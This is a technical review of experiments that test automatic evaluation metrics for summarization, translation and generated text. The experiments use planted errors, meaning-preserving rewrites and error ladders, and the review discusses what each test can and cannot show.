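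A second test exposed a fault in perplexity, which measures how predictable a text is to a language model. A perplexity of 25 means that, on average, the next token was as hard to predict as a choice among 25 equally likely options. Lower values are supposed to indicate more fluent text. He et al. made nonsense texts of 256 tokens by joining random picks from a list of the most frequent four-word sequences in their Wikipedia data. GPT-2 gave the human paragraphs a perplexity of 25.6. The nonsense scored 4.5 when the list held the ten most frequent sequences, 11.6 with 50 sequences and 18.2 with 100, all better than the human paragraphs.

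The model's token-by-token probabilities show why. They are highest near the end of each four-word sequence, because the first words of a stock phrase make the last one easy to predict. After "for the first", for example, "time" is very likely. The average is therefore high for text made of familiar short phrases, even when the phrases are unconnected. A count of repeated four-word sequences easily detected the nonsense, and the researchers recommend reporting such a diversity measure alongside perplexity.

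Cutting off the end of a text also did not lower the scores given by some versions of BERTScore, BARTScore, ROUGE and several other metrics. In BERTScore, precision measures how well the output's words match the reference, and recall measures how much of the reference the output covers. Truncating a summary lowered its recall but raised its precision, and the combined score did not fall. He and colleagues suspect that different summaries of one article overlap more at the beginning than at the end, so cutting the end removes the words least likely to match. Every metric passed this test on single-sentence translations, where the gold text and the reference differed by only a few tokens. Passing on one data set is therefore weak evidence that a metric will pass on another whose references are less similar to the outputs.

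A metric that passes many such tests is not necessarily the best choice. BLEU passed all the translation tests, although metrics built on language models agree better with human ratings. He et al. conclude only that a metric which fails a test needs work on that point, and they acknowledge that their artificial errors cover real ones poorly.

### Errors modelled on a checker's real mistakes

In *Are Factuality Checkers Reliable?*, Chen, Liu and Qiu (2021) tried to plant errors that resemble real ones. Their test collection, AdvFact, is for factuality checkers, programs that decide whether a source document supports a summary sentence. They started with 140 summary sentences that a checker called FactCC had misjudged and sorted the mistakes by cause. The largest group (31.4%) was correct sentences that FactCC rejected because they left out a detail. Another 17.0% came from trouble with names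 and pronouns for the same person, and 12.4% from replaced verbs, adjectives and nouns.

They then turned four of the causes into automatic edits. One swaps a word for its antonym, one alters numbers and dates, one replaces names, and one deletes a clause or phrase, which should leave the sentence true. They applied each edit to six sets of sentences, which gave 24 test sets, and ran six checkers on them. In a hand check of 50 examples per edit, about 85% were grammatical and more than 90% had the right label, so some of the labels in the test sets are wrong.

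On one set of real summary sentences, FactCC's accuracy fell from 86.08% to 12.99% after antonym swaps. Every swapped sentence is false, so FactCC accepted 87% of them as true. Its training explains the failure well, because the artificial errors it learned from included swapped names and numbers but no swapped verbs or adjectives. On the same set, its accuracy after name replacements was 86.59%.

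Accuracy on planted errors alone can also overstate a checker's ability, because a checker that rejects most sentences can catch many errors without telling true sentences from false ones. FactCC rejected 59% of the unedited sentences from human reference summaries, whose wording was far from the article's, so its accuracy on them was 41%. After the antonym swap, its accuracy rose to 63%, although its rejection rate rose by only about four points.

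Chen and colleagues then retrained FactCC on a sample of 50 million of its original training examples, with and without 34,912 extra examples made by their own edits. On another set of summaries, the extra examples raised accuracy on antonym swaps from 16% to 80%, but accuracy on the unedited summaries only from 82.7% to 85.3%. On the set where FactCC had scored 86.08%, they raised accuracy on antonym swaps from 9% to 80%, while accuracy on the unedited summaries stayed at 88%. Correcting FactCC's almost complete failure to detect antonym swaps barely changed its results on real text, presumably because few real summaries contained that kind of error.

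The main limit of planted-error experiments is that they measure how often a metric misses an error but not how often the generator makes it. The number of bad texts that get past the metric depends on both. Suppose one summary in 500 reverses a verb and the metric misses nine out of ten of these. About two bad summaries per thousand get through. If one summary in ten contains a wrong name and the metric misses a fifth of those, 20 per thousand get through. A planted-error test would still make the reversed verbs look like the much worse weakness.

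### Errors written by people

Rules produce only the errors that a program can make. Generated summaries vary in length, content and number of errors, so nobody can trace a low score to one mistake. Ma, Cao and colleagues (2022) therefore paid crowd workers to write the errors for *BUMP*. The workers took human-written summaries of 200 news articles and introduced one error at a time with the smallest edit they could make. In a story about football transfers, for example, one worker changed "homegrown" to "foreign".

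The result is 889 minimal pairs. For 693 of them, workers had to introduce a specified type of error, and for the other 196 they could choose. There are seven types. An error can concern the action, the people or things involved, or the circumstances (such as time and place), and each of these can be intrinsic (reusing information from the article) or extrinsic (adding new information). The seventh type is a pronoun or other expression that refers to the wrong thing. The researchers checked every edit by hand and corrected the label on 16% of the 693 with a specified type.

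Ma and colleagues report two signs that the errors in BUMP differ from machine-made ones. A summarization model gave the edited summaries lower probabilities than its own summaries of the same articles. The metrics also had AUCs of mostly 0.5 to 0.7 on BUMP, against 0.70 to 0.84 on a similar news data set with machine-written summaries. The AUC gap also reflects the size of the edits, because a BUMP error changes as little text as possible and would be hard to spot whoever wrote it. The low probabilities show that earlier tests had missed a kind of error, but they also suggest that a summarizer would rarely make it.

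The freely chosen errors were often subtler. One summary described a burglary in which thieves entered through a building's "communal elevator shaft". When a worker changed the shaft to a staircase, 9 of the 12 metrics scored the original higher. Only 4 did when another worker changed "communal" to "private", which contradicts the article just by implication.

Ma and colleagues measured both paired accuracy, which they call consistency, and AUC. The two gave very different rankings on the 693 specified errors:

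| Metric | Paired accuracy | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| BARTScore | 91.9% | 0.601 |
| CoCo | 90.8% | 0.564 |
| QAFactEval | 84.0% | 0.715 |
| BLEU | 66.1% | 0.506 |
| Q² | 65.7% | 0.642 |
| FactCC | 59.5% | 0.572 |

BARTScore and CoCo both rely on the probability of a summary under a language model. Changing one word to something the article does not support usually lowers that probability a little, so these metrics score the original summary above the altered one in most pairs. But topic and phrasing often change the probability more than a single error does, which keeps the AUC low.

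QAFactEval and Q² instead compare answers to questions about the summary with answers from the article, so their scores depend less on phrasing. They can fail to separate a pair when no question covers the altered word, because both versions then get the same score. Of the two leading metrics, BARTScore would be better for choosing between two summaries of one article, and QAFactEval for flagging bad summaries in a mixed batch. Some of the original news summaries may contain errors. This would lower a good metric's AUC, which treats the originals as correct, but not its paired accuracy, because the edited version is still worse.

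Intrinsic errors were harder for nearly every metric to detect. BLEU, with the article as its reference, got 76.2% of pairs right on extrinsic errors and 51.5% on intrinsic ones, about the same as guessing. An intrinsic error uses words that already occur in the article, so counting shared words does little to detect it.

Later metrics still have this problem. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (2025) tests specialized models and LLMs given a scoring prompt. It separates easy examples, which a shallow classifier can judge from surface features, from hard ones that require more reasoning, and every metric did much worse on the hard ones. It also reverses the usual procedure by correcting errors instead of planting them. Some metrics' scores changed less after these corrections than after edits that left the facts unchanged. A ChatGPT prompt was the most reliable method tested.

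### Challenge sets for translation metrics

In machine translation, researchers collect such pairs into challenge sets, grouped by linguistic phenomenon. The best known, ACES, covers 68 phenomena, and DEMETR also grades its errors by severity. The annual translation conference WMT runs a contest to build new challenge sets. Under its 2026 rules, research teams called Breakers write examples that they expect metrics to misjudge. The organizers add these to the test data that metric developers have to score, so developers can't tune their metrics to the new examples in advance. The Breakers then receive the scores and analyze them.

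*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2025 challenge sets showed current metrics still had major weaknesses. Some metrics gave good scores to fluent text with an unrelated meaning. The sets also revealed systematic gender bias, erratic scores on very poor or unusual outputs, and weak agreement with human judgments for languages with little training data.

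*Evaluating Multilingual Sentence Embeddings for Translation Error Detection* (Kalogeros, Ntalakas and colleagues, August 2026) paired 1,850 English sentences with a correct Greek translation and a copy containing one error. Two translation experts reviewed the examples, which cover 15 kinds of error. The metrics scored each Greek candidate using only the English source, with no reference translation. COMETKiwi, a version of COMET that needs no reference, scored the correct translation higher in 94.49% of pairs. The best of five general-purpose embedding models, which only measure how similar the two sentences are, did so in 89.30%.

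COMETKiwi was better than the embedding models on several difficult categories, including tense, pronouns and who did what to whom. But it was markedly weaker on dates and times, and worse than the embedding models on numbers. Errors of these kinds change little of the text but can matter a great deal to someone reading a timetable or a contract. The tested version dates from 2022, but the WMT organizers still used it as a baseline in 2025. Kalogeros and colleagues suggest combining the two kinds of model because their weaknesses differ.

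Choosing the better of two nearly identical sentences is also much easier than finding an error with no clean copy for comparison. Another part of the 2025 WMT contest tested the harder task on the outputs of real translation systems. Programs had to mark the characters that contained an error and say whether it was major or minor. Lavie and colleagues compared the marks with a human annotator's using character-level F1. The best submission averaged 13.47% over 16 language pairs. On the 14 pairs with two sets of annotations, a second human annotator averaged 47.48% against the first.

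## Experiments that change the wording and keep the meaning

A metric that catches every planted error may still penalize good writing. To check for this, testers edit a text without changing its meaning and score both versions against the same reference or source. For example, "The clinic closes at six on Fridays" might become "On Fridays the clinic shuts at 6 p.m." The two scores should match. The edits include paraphrases, synonyms, contractions, simpler sentences, a new sentence order and small typos.

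Confirming that an edit is harmless is harder than confirming that it is harmful. If a clinic closes at six, changing the time to "nine" is clearly an error, but people can disagree about whether a paraphrase keeps the meaning.

### Synonyms and typos in stories

Guan, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *OpenMEVA*, built an early test of this kind for metrics that score computer-written stories. They took stories by people and swapped words for synonyms from a dictionary database, replaced sentences with paraphrases, deleted unneeded commas, and contracted or expanded forms such as "I'll". They also added typos to fewer than 2% of the words. Each original got the label 1 and each edited version the label 0, and the researchers correlated the labels with the metric's scores. A correlation near 0 means that the score gives no clue to which version is which. These are the results for stories of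 about 50 words:

| Edit | Perplexity | UNION | RUBER-BERT without references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synonym | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.03 |
| Paraphrase | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.03 |
| Punctuation | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.01 |
| Contraction | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| Typo | 0.45 | 0.60 | −0.01 |

The perplexity scores come from GPT-2 fine-tuned on stories, with the sign reversed so that higher is better. Perplexity reacts to synonyms because some are rarer than the words they replace. A story with "joyful" instead of "happy" gets a worse score, although a reader would see no difference. Typos have a stronger effect because they produce strings that hardly ever appear in the model's training data. Swapping cause and effect does spoil a story, but when Guan and colleagues did this, the correlation for perplexity was only 0.16, about half the figure for a synonym.

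UNION, a model trained to distinguish human-written stories from damaged ones, has a similar problem. Its scores separated misspelled stories from clean ones (0.60) slightly more strongly than they separated stories with a repeated phrase or sentence from normal ones (0.55).

The results in the last column look excellent because that metric only scores how closely a story relates to its opening line, which a synonym, a typo or even a broken plot barely affects. On coherent and incoherent stories, its correlation with the labels stayed between −0.01 and 0.08, and its correlation with human ratings was 0.08. Its scores are steady because they hardly respond to quality, which makes it a real example of the constant metric described earlier.

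Because these correlations pool all the stories, large differences between stories can also hide a shift that affects every score.

### Rewritten summaries of long documents

Mujahid, Wright and Augenstein (2025) later measured the score changes directly in *Stress Testing Factual Consistency Metrics for Long-Document Summarization*, using 711 human-written summaries of science fiction stories, judgments of the European Court of Human Rights, and computer science papers. The sources average between 6,000 and 15,000 tokens, too long for most metrics to process at once. The researchers therefore scored each summary sentence against the source sentences most similar to it, kept the best score, and averaged these scores over the summary.

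GPT-4o then rewrote every summary in seven ways. It paraphrased the text, simplified it, condensed it, replaced common words with synonyms, reduced the variety of its vocabulary, added an unrelated sentence from the source, and introduced "logically equivalent negations", such as "not inexpensive" for "expensive". None of these edits should make a summary less faithful to its source. The scores changed most on the legal summaries:

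| Metric | Original | Paraphrased | Simplified | Condensed | Source sentence added | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck | 0.84 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.40 |
| UniEval | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.39 |
| AlignScore | 0.52 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.38 |
| SummaC-ZS | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.22 |
| SummaC-Conv | 0.33 | 0.21 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.42 | 0.23 |
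| BARTScore | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.23 | 0.07 |

MiniCheck and UniEval, two models trained to score summaries, had the most stable scores, except on the negated versions. AlignScore lost more than a quarter of its score when GPT-4o paraphrased the summary, and SummaC-Conv, which relies on an entailment model, lost more than a third. Synonyms and simpler vocabulary changed the scores of every metric except BARTScore by 0.04 or less. Most of the changes on the computer science papers were a few hundredths. Mujahid and colleagues suggest this is because several papers often contain the same fact, so a reworded sentence still matches one of them.

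BARTScore had the smallest average absolute change of any metric on the legal summaries, but it started at 0.16 and lost between a third and a half of that under most of the rewrites. On the other two collections it started at 0.03, so it could fall almost no further.

Adding a sentence copied from the source is a doubtful test of robustness, because it will usually raise the score of a metric that averages over sentences. If a legal summary has four sentences that average 0.33 and the copied sentence scores 1, the new average is 0.46. The score should rise, because a larger share of the sentences is now supported. The scoring set-up can also matter more than the wording. Adding two neighboring sentences on each side of every retrieved one raised AlignScore's average for the unedited legal summaries from 0.36 to 0.64, twice as large a change as any rewrite caused.

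### The trouble with the negated summaries

The negated summaries produce the largest drops in the table, and these drops are also the hardest to interpret. Mujahid and colleagues checked all seven kinds of rewrite by using an entailment model to compare each rewritten sentence with the original summary. The model labeled 54% to 68% of the sentences in the negated summaries as contradictions, compared with at most 5.2% for each of the other six kinds.

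Mujahid and colleagues argue that a high contradiction rate was expected because the model judges one sentence at a time, so it may flag a contradiction where another clause restores the meaning. But one of the rewrites they print does contradict the original summary, in which data-driven solvers learn from observations of fluid dynamics. In the "equivalent" version, they do not. Other sentences in that version are just as wrong.

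A steady score after negation counts as robustness only if the edits were harmless. If many of the negated summaries are false, a metric whose score held steady missed the errors, and the halved scores from MiniCheck and UniEval were appropriate. On the computer science summaries, UniEval fell from 0.73 to 0.32 after negation, while AlignScore went from 0.21 to 0.20 and SummaC-Conv from 0.23 to 0.22.

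MiniCheck and UniEval also penalize harmless negations. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) gives the example of a summary describing an author who "mistakenly believed their ACT test was on a certain day". The rewrite said the author "did not realize their ACT test was not on the day they ...", which is clumsier but means the same. Rephrasings like this often lowered both metrics' scores. The drops in the long-document test therefore probably mix justified and unjustified penalties, and only people reading the summaries against their sources could separate the two.

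Ramprasad and Wallace could also judge the size of a score change better, because they compared it with the gain from the human corrections mentioned earlier. GPT-4 rewrote the same faulty summaries without correcting anything. The scores from QuestEval, which asks and answers questions about the summary, barely changed after the human corrections. Most of the other metrics gave a higher score when the rewrite only added a random sentence from the source, and the gain was often as large as for a real correction, although the error was still there. Some specialized metrics also gave higher scores to summaries padded with empty phrases. Only the ChatGPT prompt consistently scored corrected summaries higher and gave fairly steady scores otherwise. Ramprasad and Wallace acknowledge that GPT-4 may have introduced some new errors, though they believe this was rare.

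### Who decides that an edit is harmless

The easiest safeguard is to instruct the rewriting model to preserve the meaning. Mujahid and colleagues told GPT-4o not to omit information or alter the meaning, but one of their prompts also asked for a more concise text, which is hard to write without omitting something. *Same Patient, Different Words, Different Diagnosis?* (2026) criticizes an older paraphrase test, which evaluated language models rather than metrics, for not verifying that the paraphrases kept the meaning.

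An entailment model provides such a step, but it has two gaps. SummaC uses the same kind of model, so the check and the metric may miss the same errors. Counting contradictions also misses anything a rewrite adds or loses. In a simplified legal summary quoted by Mujahid and colleagues, "a draft ministerial decision following the Board's proposal" became "a draft from the Board". No sentence in the summary flatly contradicts the original, but the change in who wrote the draft may well matter to a lawyer.

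Kulkarni, Yari and colleagues (2025) checked their paraphrases more strictly in *Revisiting Metric Reliability for Fine-grained Evaluation of Machine Translation and Summarization*. To test metrics in Hindi, Bengali, Marathi, Gujarati, Tamil and Telugu, they had GPT-4.1 paraphrase up to 150 human-written summaries per language. A native speaker checked each paraphrase for meaning, grammar, clarity and detail, and made small repairs where needed. A second native speaker then reviewed it, and they kept only paraphrases that both speakers approved.

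COMET's score barely changed under these paraphrases or when a program replaced words with synonyms. That result is more convincing than a similar one from unchecked rewrites. ROUGE was more sensitive to the edits overall than COMET or BERTScore, as expected of a metric that counts shared words.

Other edits in the same study deliberately damaged the human-written texts. For translations, shuffling words within a four-token window caused the biggest drops in both COMET's score and its agreement with human ratings. For summaries, deleting a sentence caused the biggest score drop. A metric should score a text lower when it gets worse, so the size of these drops alone proves little, although Kulkarni and colleagues describe them as limitations. COMET failed more clearly on negation. Negating the verb lowered its score a lot in Tamil and Telugu but had little effect in the other four languages.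 In Hindi, reversing a sentence's meaning this way changed the score only slightly more than paraphrasing it did.

Careful reading can settle whether two texts mean the same, but whether the difference in form matters depends on what the metric is supposed to measure. Guan and colleagues treat typos as harmless, while *MENLI* (Chen and Eger, 2023) includes a spelling mistake among the errors that a good metric must penalize. Both choices are defensible, but a metric can't pass both tests. Sentence order raises the same difficulty, because reordering sentences doesn't affect whether each fact is correct but can make a story incoherent.

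Whether an edit is harmless also depends on the reader's purpose. One typo rule in *OpenMEVA* swaps two adjacent characters. In a story, this turns "orange" into "ornage", which misleads nobody, but in a prescription it could turn 15 mg into 51 mg. Removing a hedge can be just as risky. A model asked to simplify a text may turn "the scan may show a fracture" into "the scan shows a fracture". The two statements are compatible, so a check for contradictions could pass the edit, but a clinician would need to judge whether it is harmless in a radiology report.

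### Polished peer reviews

Reviewers of scientific papers increasingly use language models to polish their prose. *Judging a Review by its Cover* (Amirshahi, Ebrahimi and colleagues, 2026) compares 674 human reviews from two machine learning conferences with 4,044 rewrites by language models, six per review, which were meant to keep every judgment, argument and recommendation. GPT-5-mini scored the originals and the rewrites on 29 published metrics for the content of reviews, such as depth of analysis or fairness. The study left out metrics for clarity and presentation because polishing should change those scores.

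They ran two statistical tests on each metric. The first checked whether the rewrites scored systematically higher or lower than the originals. Finding no significant difference does not establish robustness, because a test on noisy data can easily miss a real one. So they also ran an equivalence test, which assumes that the average shift is at least as large as some tolerance and passes a metric only if there is strong enough evidence against that assumption. Twenty-three of the 29 metrics shifted significantly, and only six passed the equivalence test.

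Polishing usually raised scores in three of the four families of metrics. In one of them, RottenReviews, comprehensiveness rose by 0.38 on a 5-point scale and the overall score by 5.6 points out of 100. In the fourth, ScholarPeer, which compares each review with a human-written one, scores fell, including a drop of 1.2 points in analytical depth on a 1–10 scale. Amirshahi and colleagues suggest that the polished text may have looked less like the human-written review.

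The six robust metrics mostly measure concrete things, such as the number of insights in a review or whether it contains criticism. Good prose swayed broad judgments of quality more easily. The evidence that some metrics are robust is weaker than the evidence that others are not. When Gemini 2.5 Flash replaced GPT-5-mini as the judge, 24 of the 29 metrics kept their classification, but three of the six robust ones did not.

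Computer science students checked 50 of the rewrites, and in 94% of their judgments the two versions gave an author essentially equivalent feedback. The remaining 6% can't explain the larger shifts. To cause the whole rise in comprehensiveness, they would have had to gain more than 6 points on average on a 5-point scale. They could explain some of the smaller shifts, such as the rise of 0.018 in the average score for giving examples, on a scale from 0 to 1. That would require an average gain of only 0.3 from 6% of the rewrites.

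Amirshahi and colleagues set the tolerance in their equivalence test at a fifth of the standard deviation of the score changes, so the more a metric's changes vary, the more it can shift on average and still pass. The count of insights had a standard deviation of 4.6 and passed with an average change of −0.36. A metric for relevance failed although it shifted by only 0.012 on a 5-point scale, because its changes were so uniform that the tolerance was also 0.012. A user would hardly notice that shift, but the insight count for a single review may change by several after a rewording. Amirshahi and colleagues acknowledge that their classification depends on the tolerance they chose.

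### Small changes and reversed rankings

Whether a shift matters depends on how close together the competing texts are. Suppose two summaries differ by $d$ in score, and rewording shifts each score independently and at random, following a bell curve with a standard deviation of $s$ around zero. The chance that rewording both summaries reverses their order is

$$P(\text{reversal}) = \Phi\left(-\frac{d}{s\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

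where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. With $d = 0.01$ and $s = 0.01$ the chance is 24%. The average absolute change is only 0.008, so on a scale from 0 to 1 the metric has a stability of 0.99 and still reverses about one such comparison in four.

*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found a lot of this reordering in scores for short descriptions of what individual features inside a language model respond to. The researchers paraphrased each description three times. The versions had an average embedding similarity of 0.945, where 1 is identical, but the features often changed rank from one version to the next. Rankings were less stable with paraphrases by GPT-4o-mini than with paraphrases by Gemini Flash, so a robustness figure depends partly on the choice of paraphraser.

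Random shifts matter much less for whole systems. If the shifts are independent and have a standard deviation of 0.01, their average over 1,000 outputs has a standard deviation of about 0.0003. A shift in one direction does not average out. It leaves a ranking unchanged if it affects every text equally, but can distort the ranking if it affects only some of them. In the RottenReviews case, a polished review would on average overtake an unpolished one that had been up to 5.6 points better, and a conference that used the score to compare reviewers would partly be rewarding those who use a language model.

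### Testing both properties at once

A metric can be robust to typos only because it also ignores broken plots, so a robustness score needs a discrimination score beside it. Chen and Eger test both properties in a single comparison. Their reference might be "Bilateral trade has increased to more than $100 billion a year." One candidate replaces the figure with "one hundred billion dollars", and the other copies the reference but changes the figure to $814 billion. To pass, a metric must score the first candidate higher. A metric that ignores differences fails because it misses the wrong number, and one that penalizes every difference fails because the correct candidate has more of them.

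Ranking a correct paraphrase above a text with an error is much harder than telling a clean text from a damaged copy of itself. Chen and Eger note that BERTScore and similar metrics mostly got more than 95% of pairs right in *DEMETR*. In their own tests, BLEU, ROUGE, MoverScore and BERTScore did no better than chance, and sometimes worse. A wrong ranking can come from scoring the paraphrase too low or the flawed text too high, so separate figures are still useful for diagnosis. *Beyond BLEU* (2026) reports separate figures for a metric that scores sign language translation through questions and answers. One test checks whether the score holds under paraphrase, and another uses the AUC to measure how well the metric separates true paraphrases from sentences with nearly the same words and a different meaning.

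Chen and Eger also tried to improve the metrics by using entailment models to check whether the candidate and the reference imply each other. Two texts that imply each other have the same meaning, whatever their wording. In translation, these metrics beat the best untrained standard metric on the combined test by roughly 30 to 50 percentage points, but they agreed less with human ratings than the leading translation metrics did. Combining them with existing metrics improved both results.

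## Experiments that plant errors of increasing severity

Tests of monotonicity use a ladder, a series of versions of one text that get steadily worse. Testers build such ladders in two ways.

A count ladder adds one error at a time, while a severity ladder puts a single error in each version and makes it more serious each time. Suppose a station notice reads "The 9:15 train to Leeds leaves from platform 4." In a count ladder, the first version gives the wrong platform, the second also gives the wrong time, and the third also gives the wrong destination. In a severity ladder, the first version misspells "platform", the second says platform 5, and the third says 10:15, so the reader misses the train.

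Each version in a count ladder keeps the earlier errors and adds another, so few people would dispute the order. Two errors can occasionally offset each other, as "twice a week" did with the tenfold dose. But a metric can get the order right just by counting changes. A severity ladder tests whether the metric weighs errors by how serious they are, and somebody first has to decide that a wrong time is worse than a wrong platform. Li and colleagues built ladders for radiology reports, *CTest-Metric* (2026) built them for CT reports, and others use ladders of answer quality to audit LLM judges.

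### One, two or three errors in a summary

*GO FIGURE*, released by Gabriel and colleagues in 2020 and published in 2021, includes an early experiment that increases the number of planted errors step by step. The paper sets five conditions for a metric of factual accuracy. Scores for real summaries should fall between those of a random summary and the reference (boundedness). The score should follow the degree of factual accuracy (sensitivity) for every type of factual error (robustness) and in every domain (generality). It should also agree with human judgments (human correlation). "Robustness" here means catching all types of error, and none of the five conditions requires a metric to tolerate harmless edits.

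To test sensitivity, they took 500 pairs of a source text and its reference summary in each of three domains: one-sentence BBC news summaries (a data set called XSUM), longer news summaries, and summaries of written conversations. A program then planted up to one, two or three errors in each summary. Entity errors replace a name, place or pronoun, while non-entity errors negate a verb or swap an adjective for its antonym, such as "weak" for "powerful". Ten metrics scored every version against the source text, and the researchers correlated the average scores at the three levels with the number of errors. These are some of the results on XSUM, on a 100-point scale:

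| Metric and type of error | Clean | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1, non-entity | 10.61 | 10.76 | 10.86 | 10.92 | 0.98 |
| BERTScore, entity | 83.76 | 83.53 | 83.36 | 83.21 | −1.00 |
| FEQA, entity | 27.87 | 23.20 | 20.05 | 15.81 | −1.00 |
| FEQA, non-entity | 27.87 | 26.94 | 26.55 | 26.06 | −1.00 |

ROUGE-1, the version of ROUGE that counts single words, rose with each level, probably because of how the program negates verbs. It turns "bought" into "did not buy", and "did" and "not" occur in almost any news article, so the false summary shares more words with its source than the true one does. On the longer news summaries, non-entity errors left ROUGE-1 almost flat (14.37, 14.38 and 14.38). On the conversations they lowered it (26.18, 25.86 and 25.58), so a developer who tested ROUGE-1 only on conversations would conclude that it works.

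The correlation does not reflect how far a metric's score falls. BERTScore reached a correlation of −1.00 while falling only from 83.53 to 83.21. Its narrow usable range makes the raw drop look smaller than it is, but even as a share of each metric's range, BERTScore lost 15% at error level 3 and FEQA lost 45%. When the errors did not involve entities, FEQA lost only 7% of its range, and its correlation was again −1.00.

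Summaries also contain fewer errors on average than their level number, because the program could not always find something to change. At level 3, the XSUM summaries had on average 1.61 entity errors or 1.28 non-entity errors. At level 1, 41% of the summaries in the entity test had no errors. If the averages include these unchanged summaries, as they appear to, BERTScore's drop of 0.23 points at level 1 is about 0.39 points per changed summary.

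### The same metrics on real summaries

Gabriel and colleagues then had the language model T5 write summaries, and annotators labeled the factual errors in 250 news summaries and 250 conversation summaries. The correlations between errors and scores were much weaker than those for planted errors. The strongest was −0.17 on the news summaries, for BERTScore, and −0.14 on the conversations, for SummaQA, which draws questions from the source and tries to answer them from the summary. Only these two of the twenty correlations were statistically significant. FEQA, among the best metrics on planted errors, had correlations of 0.04 and −0.03.

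The two sets of correlations are not directly comparable. The coefficients near −1 are computed from three averages, each over 500 summaries, whereas the later ones are computed from single summaries, whose topics and wording add noise. The human labels are noisy too. On 30 summaries, three annotators reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.32 (a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is chance), and a single annotator labeled most of the rest. If 0.32 is a rough guide to the labels' reliability, the ceiling that Xiao and colleagues describe would limit even a perfectly reliable metric to a correlation of about 0.57. This is more than three times the best result, so noisy labels explain only part of the shortfall.

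Planted errors were better at exposing bad metrics than at confirming good ones. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L (which looks for the longest shared word sequence) both rose as non-entity errors increased on XSUM, and neither correlated in the right direction on real news summaries. FEQA passed the planted-error test but failed on real summaries. Gabriel and colleagues conclude that a metric still needs testing on expert-labeled summaries.

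*XQ-MEval* (2026) found the same gap between averages and single texts with a longer ladder of error counts, in translation from English into nine languages. GPT-4o planted major errors (additions, omissions, mistranslations and untranslated text) in human translations of 102 sentences, and native speakers removed the unsuitable errors. The researchers then combined the rest to make translations with zero to five errors. MQM, a common scheme for human rating of translations, deducts five points for each major error, so the correct score of every translation is known in advance. When the researchers assembled artificial translation systems from these sentences, seven learned metrics had Kendall correlations of 0.80 to 0.90 with the correct scores. (The correlations are positive because both scores fall as errors increase.) For single translations, the correlations were 0.32 to 0.50.

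Metrics also gave different scores to translations with the same number of errors in different languages, and the scores fell at different rates as errors accumulated. A Lao translation with one error could therefore score below a French one with two, which a test in one language would not show.

### Answers that get worse in four steps

*GO FIGURE* predates LLM judges. *Can We Trust the Judges?* (Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, 2026) compared such judges with metrics that split a text into separate claims. The article dates from September 2026, but its experiments are from 2025 and used models from that year or earlier.

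The researchers took 100 questions that people had typed into Google, each with a reference answer of 250 to 700 characters. Their pipeline turns each answer into five versions, A0 to A4:

1. A language model paraphrases the reference answer to make A0, which should be fully correct.
2. A parser marks phrases that carry facts, such as dates, amounts and places. It skips grammatical subjects, and a filter removes any phrase that shares a content word with the question.
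3. A language model ranks the remaining phrases by importance, and the pipeline keeps about the top 80%.
4. The pipeline deals these phrases into four groups, so that each group mixes more and less important facts, and shuffles the groups.
5. A language model replaces the facts in one group with plausible falsehoods to make A1. It then changes a second group in A1 to make A2, and continues up to A4.

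For the question "When did Korea separate into North and South?", A1 shortens the Japanese occupation from 35 years to 25 and moves the dividing line from the 38th parallel to the 36th. A3 changes the year from 1945 to 1950, and A4 replaces World War II with World War I.

To check the pipeline, a human expert wrote the same five levels for 20 questions. Two evaluators compared the two versions of each level blind and either chose the one that better fitted the intended level, accepted both or rejected both. Excluding A0, where nearly all pairs were ties, 66 of the remaining 80 pairs (82.5%) were ties, and Gharsallah and colleagues conclude that the pipeline is not inferior to the expert.

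The evidence is weaker than 82.5% sounds. Both evaluators accepted both versions in only 32 pairs, and the other 34 ties are pairs where one evaluator accepted both and the other had a preference. The two gave the same verdict on 41 of the 80 pairs, or 51%. Given how often each of them used each verdict, chance alone would produce 45%. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is therefore

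$$\kappa = \frac{0.5125 - 0.450}{1 - 0.450} \approx 0.113$$

where 1 would be perfect agreement. The evaluators also never ranked the levels against one another, so the comparison does not establish that the four steps are equally large.

The test's claim-splitting metric was *Factual Correctness* from Ragas, a library for evaluating language model applications. A language model breaks the answer and the reference into claims, and the metric checks whether each text's claims are supported by the other text. Suppose the answer is that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, and the reference adds its height. The reference supports the answer's only claim, so precision is 1. The answer covers one of the reference's two claims, so recall is 0.5, and F1 is 0.67. Gharsallah and colleagues also built a cheaper variant, in which an open model splits the text and a small entailment model checks the claims.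 The LLM judges were six open models that were given the reference answer and graded each version from 1 to 5.

| Method | Model | Pearson | Kendall |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM judge | Prometheus 2 (7B) | −0.62 | −0.70 |
| LLM judge | Llama 3.3 (70B) | −0.74 | −0.86 |
| Ragas | GPT-4o-mini | −0.87 | −0.95 |
| Open model and entailment model | Llama 3.3 (70B) | −0.83 | −0.94 |
| Open model and entailment model | Gemma 3 (12B) | −0.82 | −0.96 |

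The other four judges had Kendall values between −0.72 and −0.81. The method seems to matter more than the choice of model, because Llama 3.3 did better when it split claims for the entailment model than when it graded the answers itself.

### Does the ladder favor metrics that count claims?

If an answer and its reference each contain $n$ claims, and $k$ of the answer's claims are false versions of the reference's, then precision and recall are both $(n-k)/n$, and so

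$$F_1 = 1 - \frac{k}{n}$$

Each step of the ladder falsifies another group of facts, so $k$ rises by about the same amount each time. The score should fall in a nearly straight line to about 0.2 at A4, where a fifth of the facts remain intact, and Ragas' average did. Gharsallah and colleagues take this as a sign that the metric is well calibrated, but one would also expect it when a metric counts what the researchers increased at each step.

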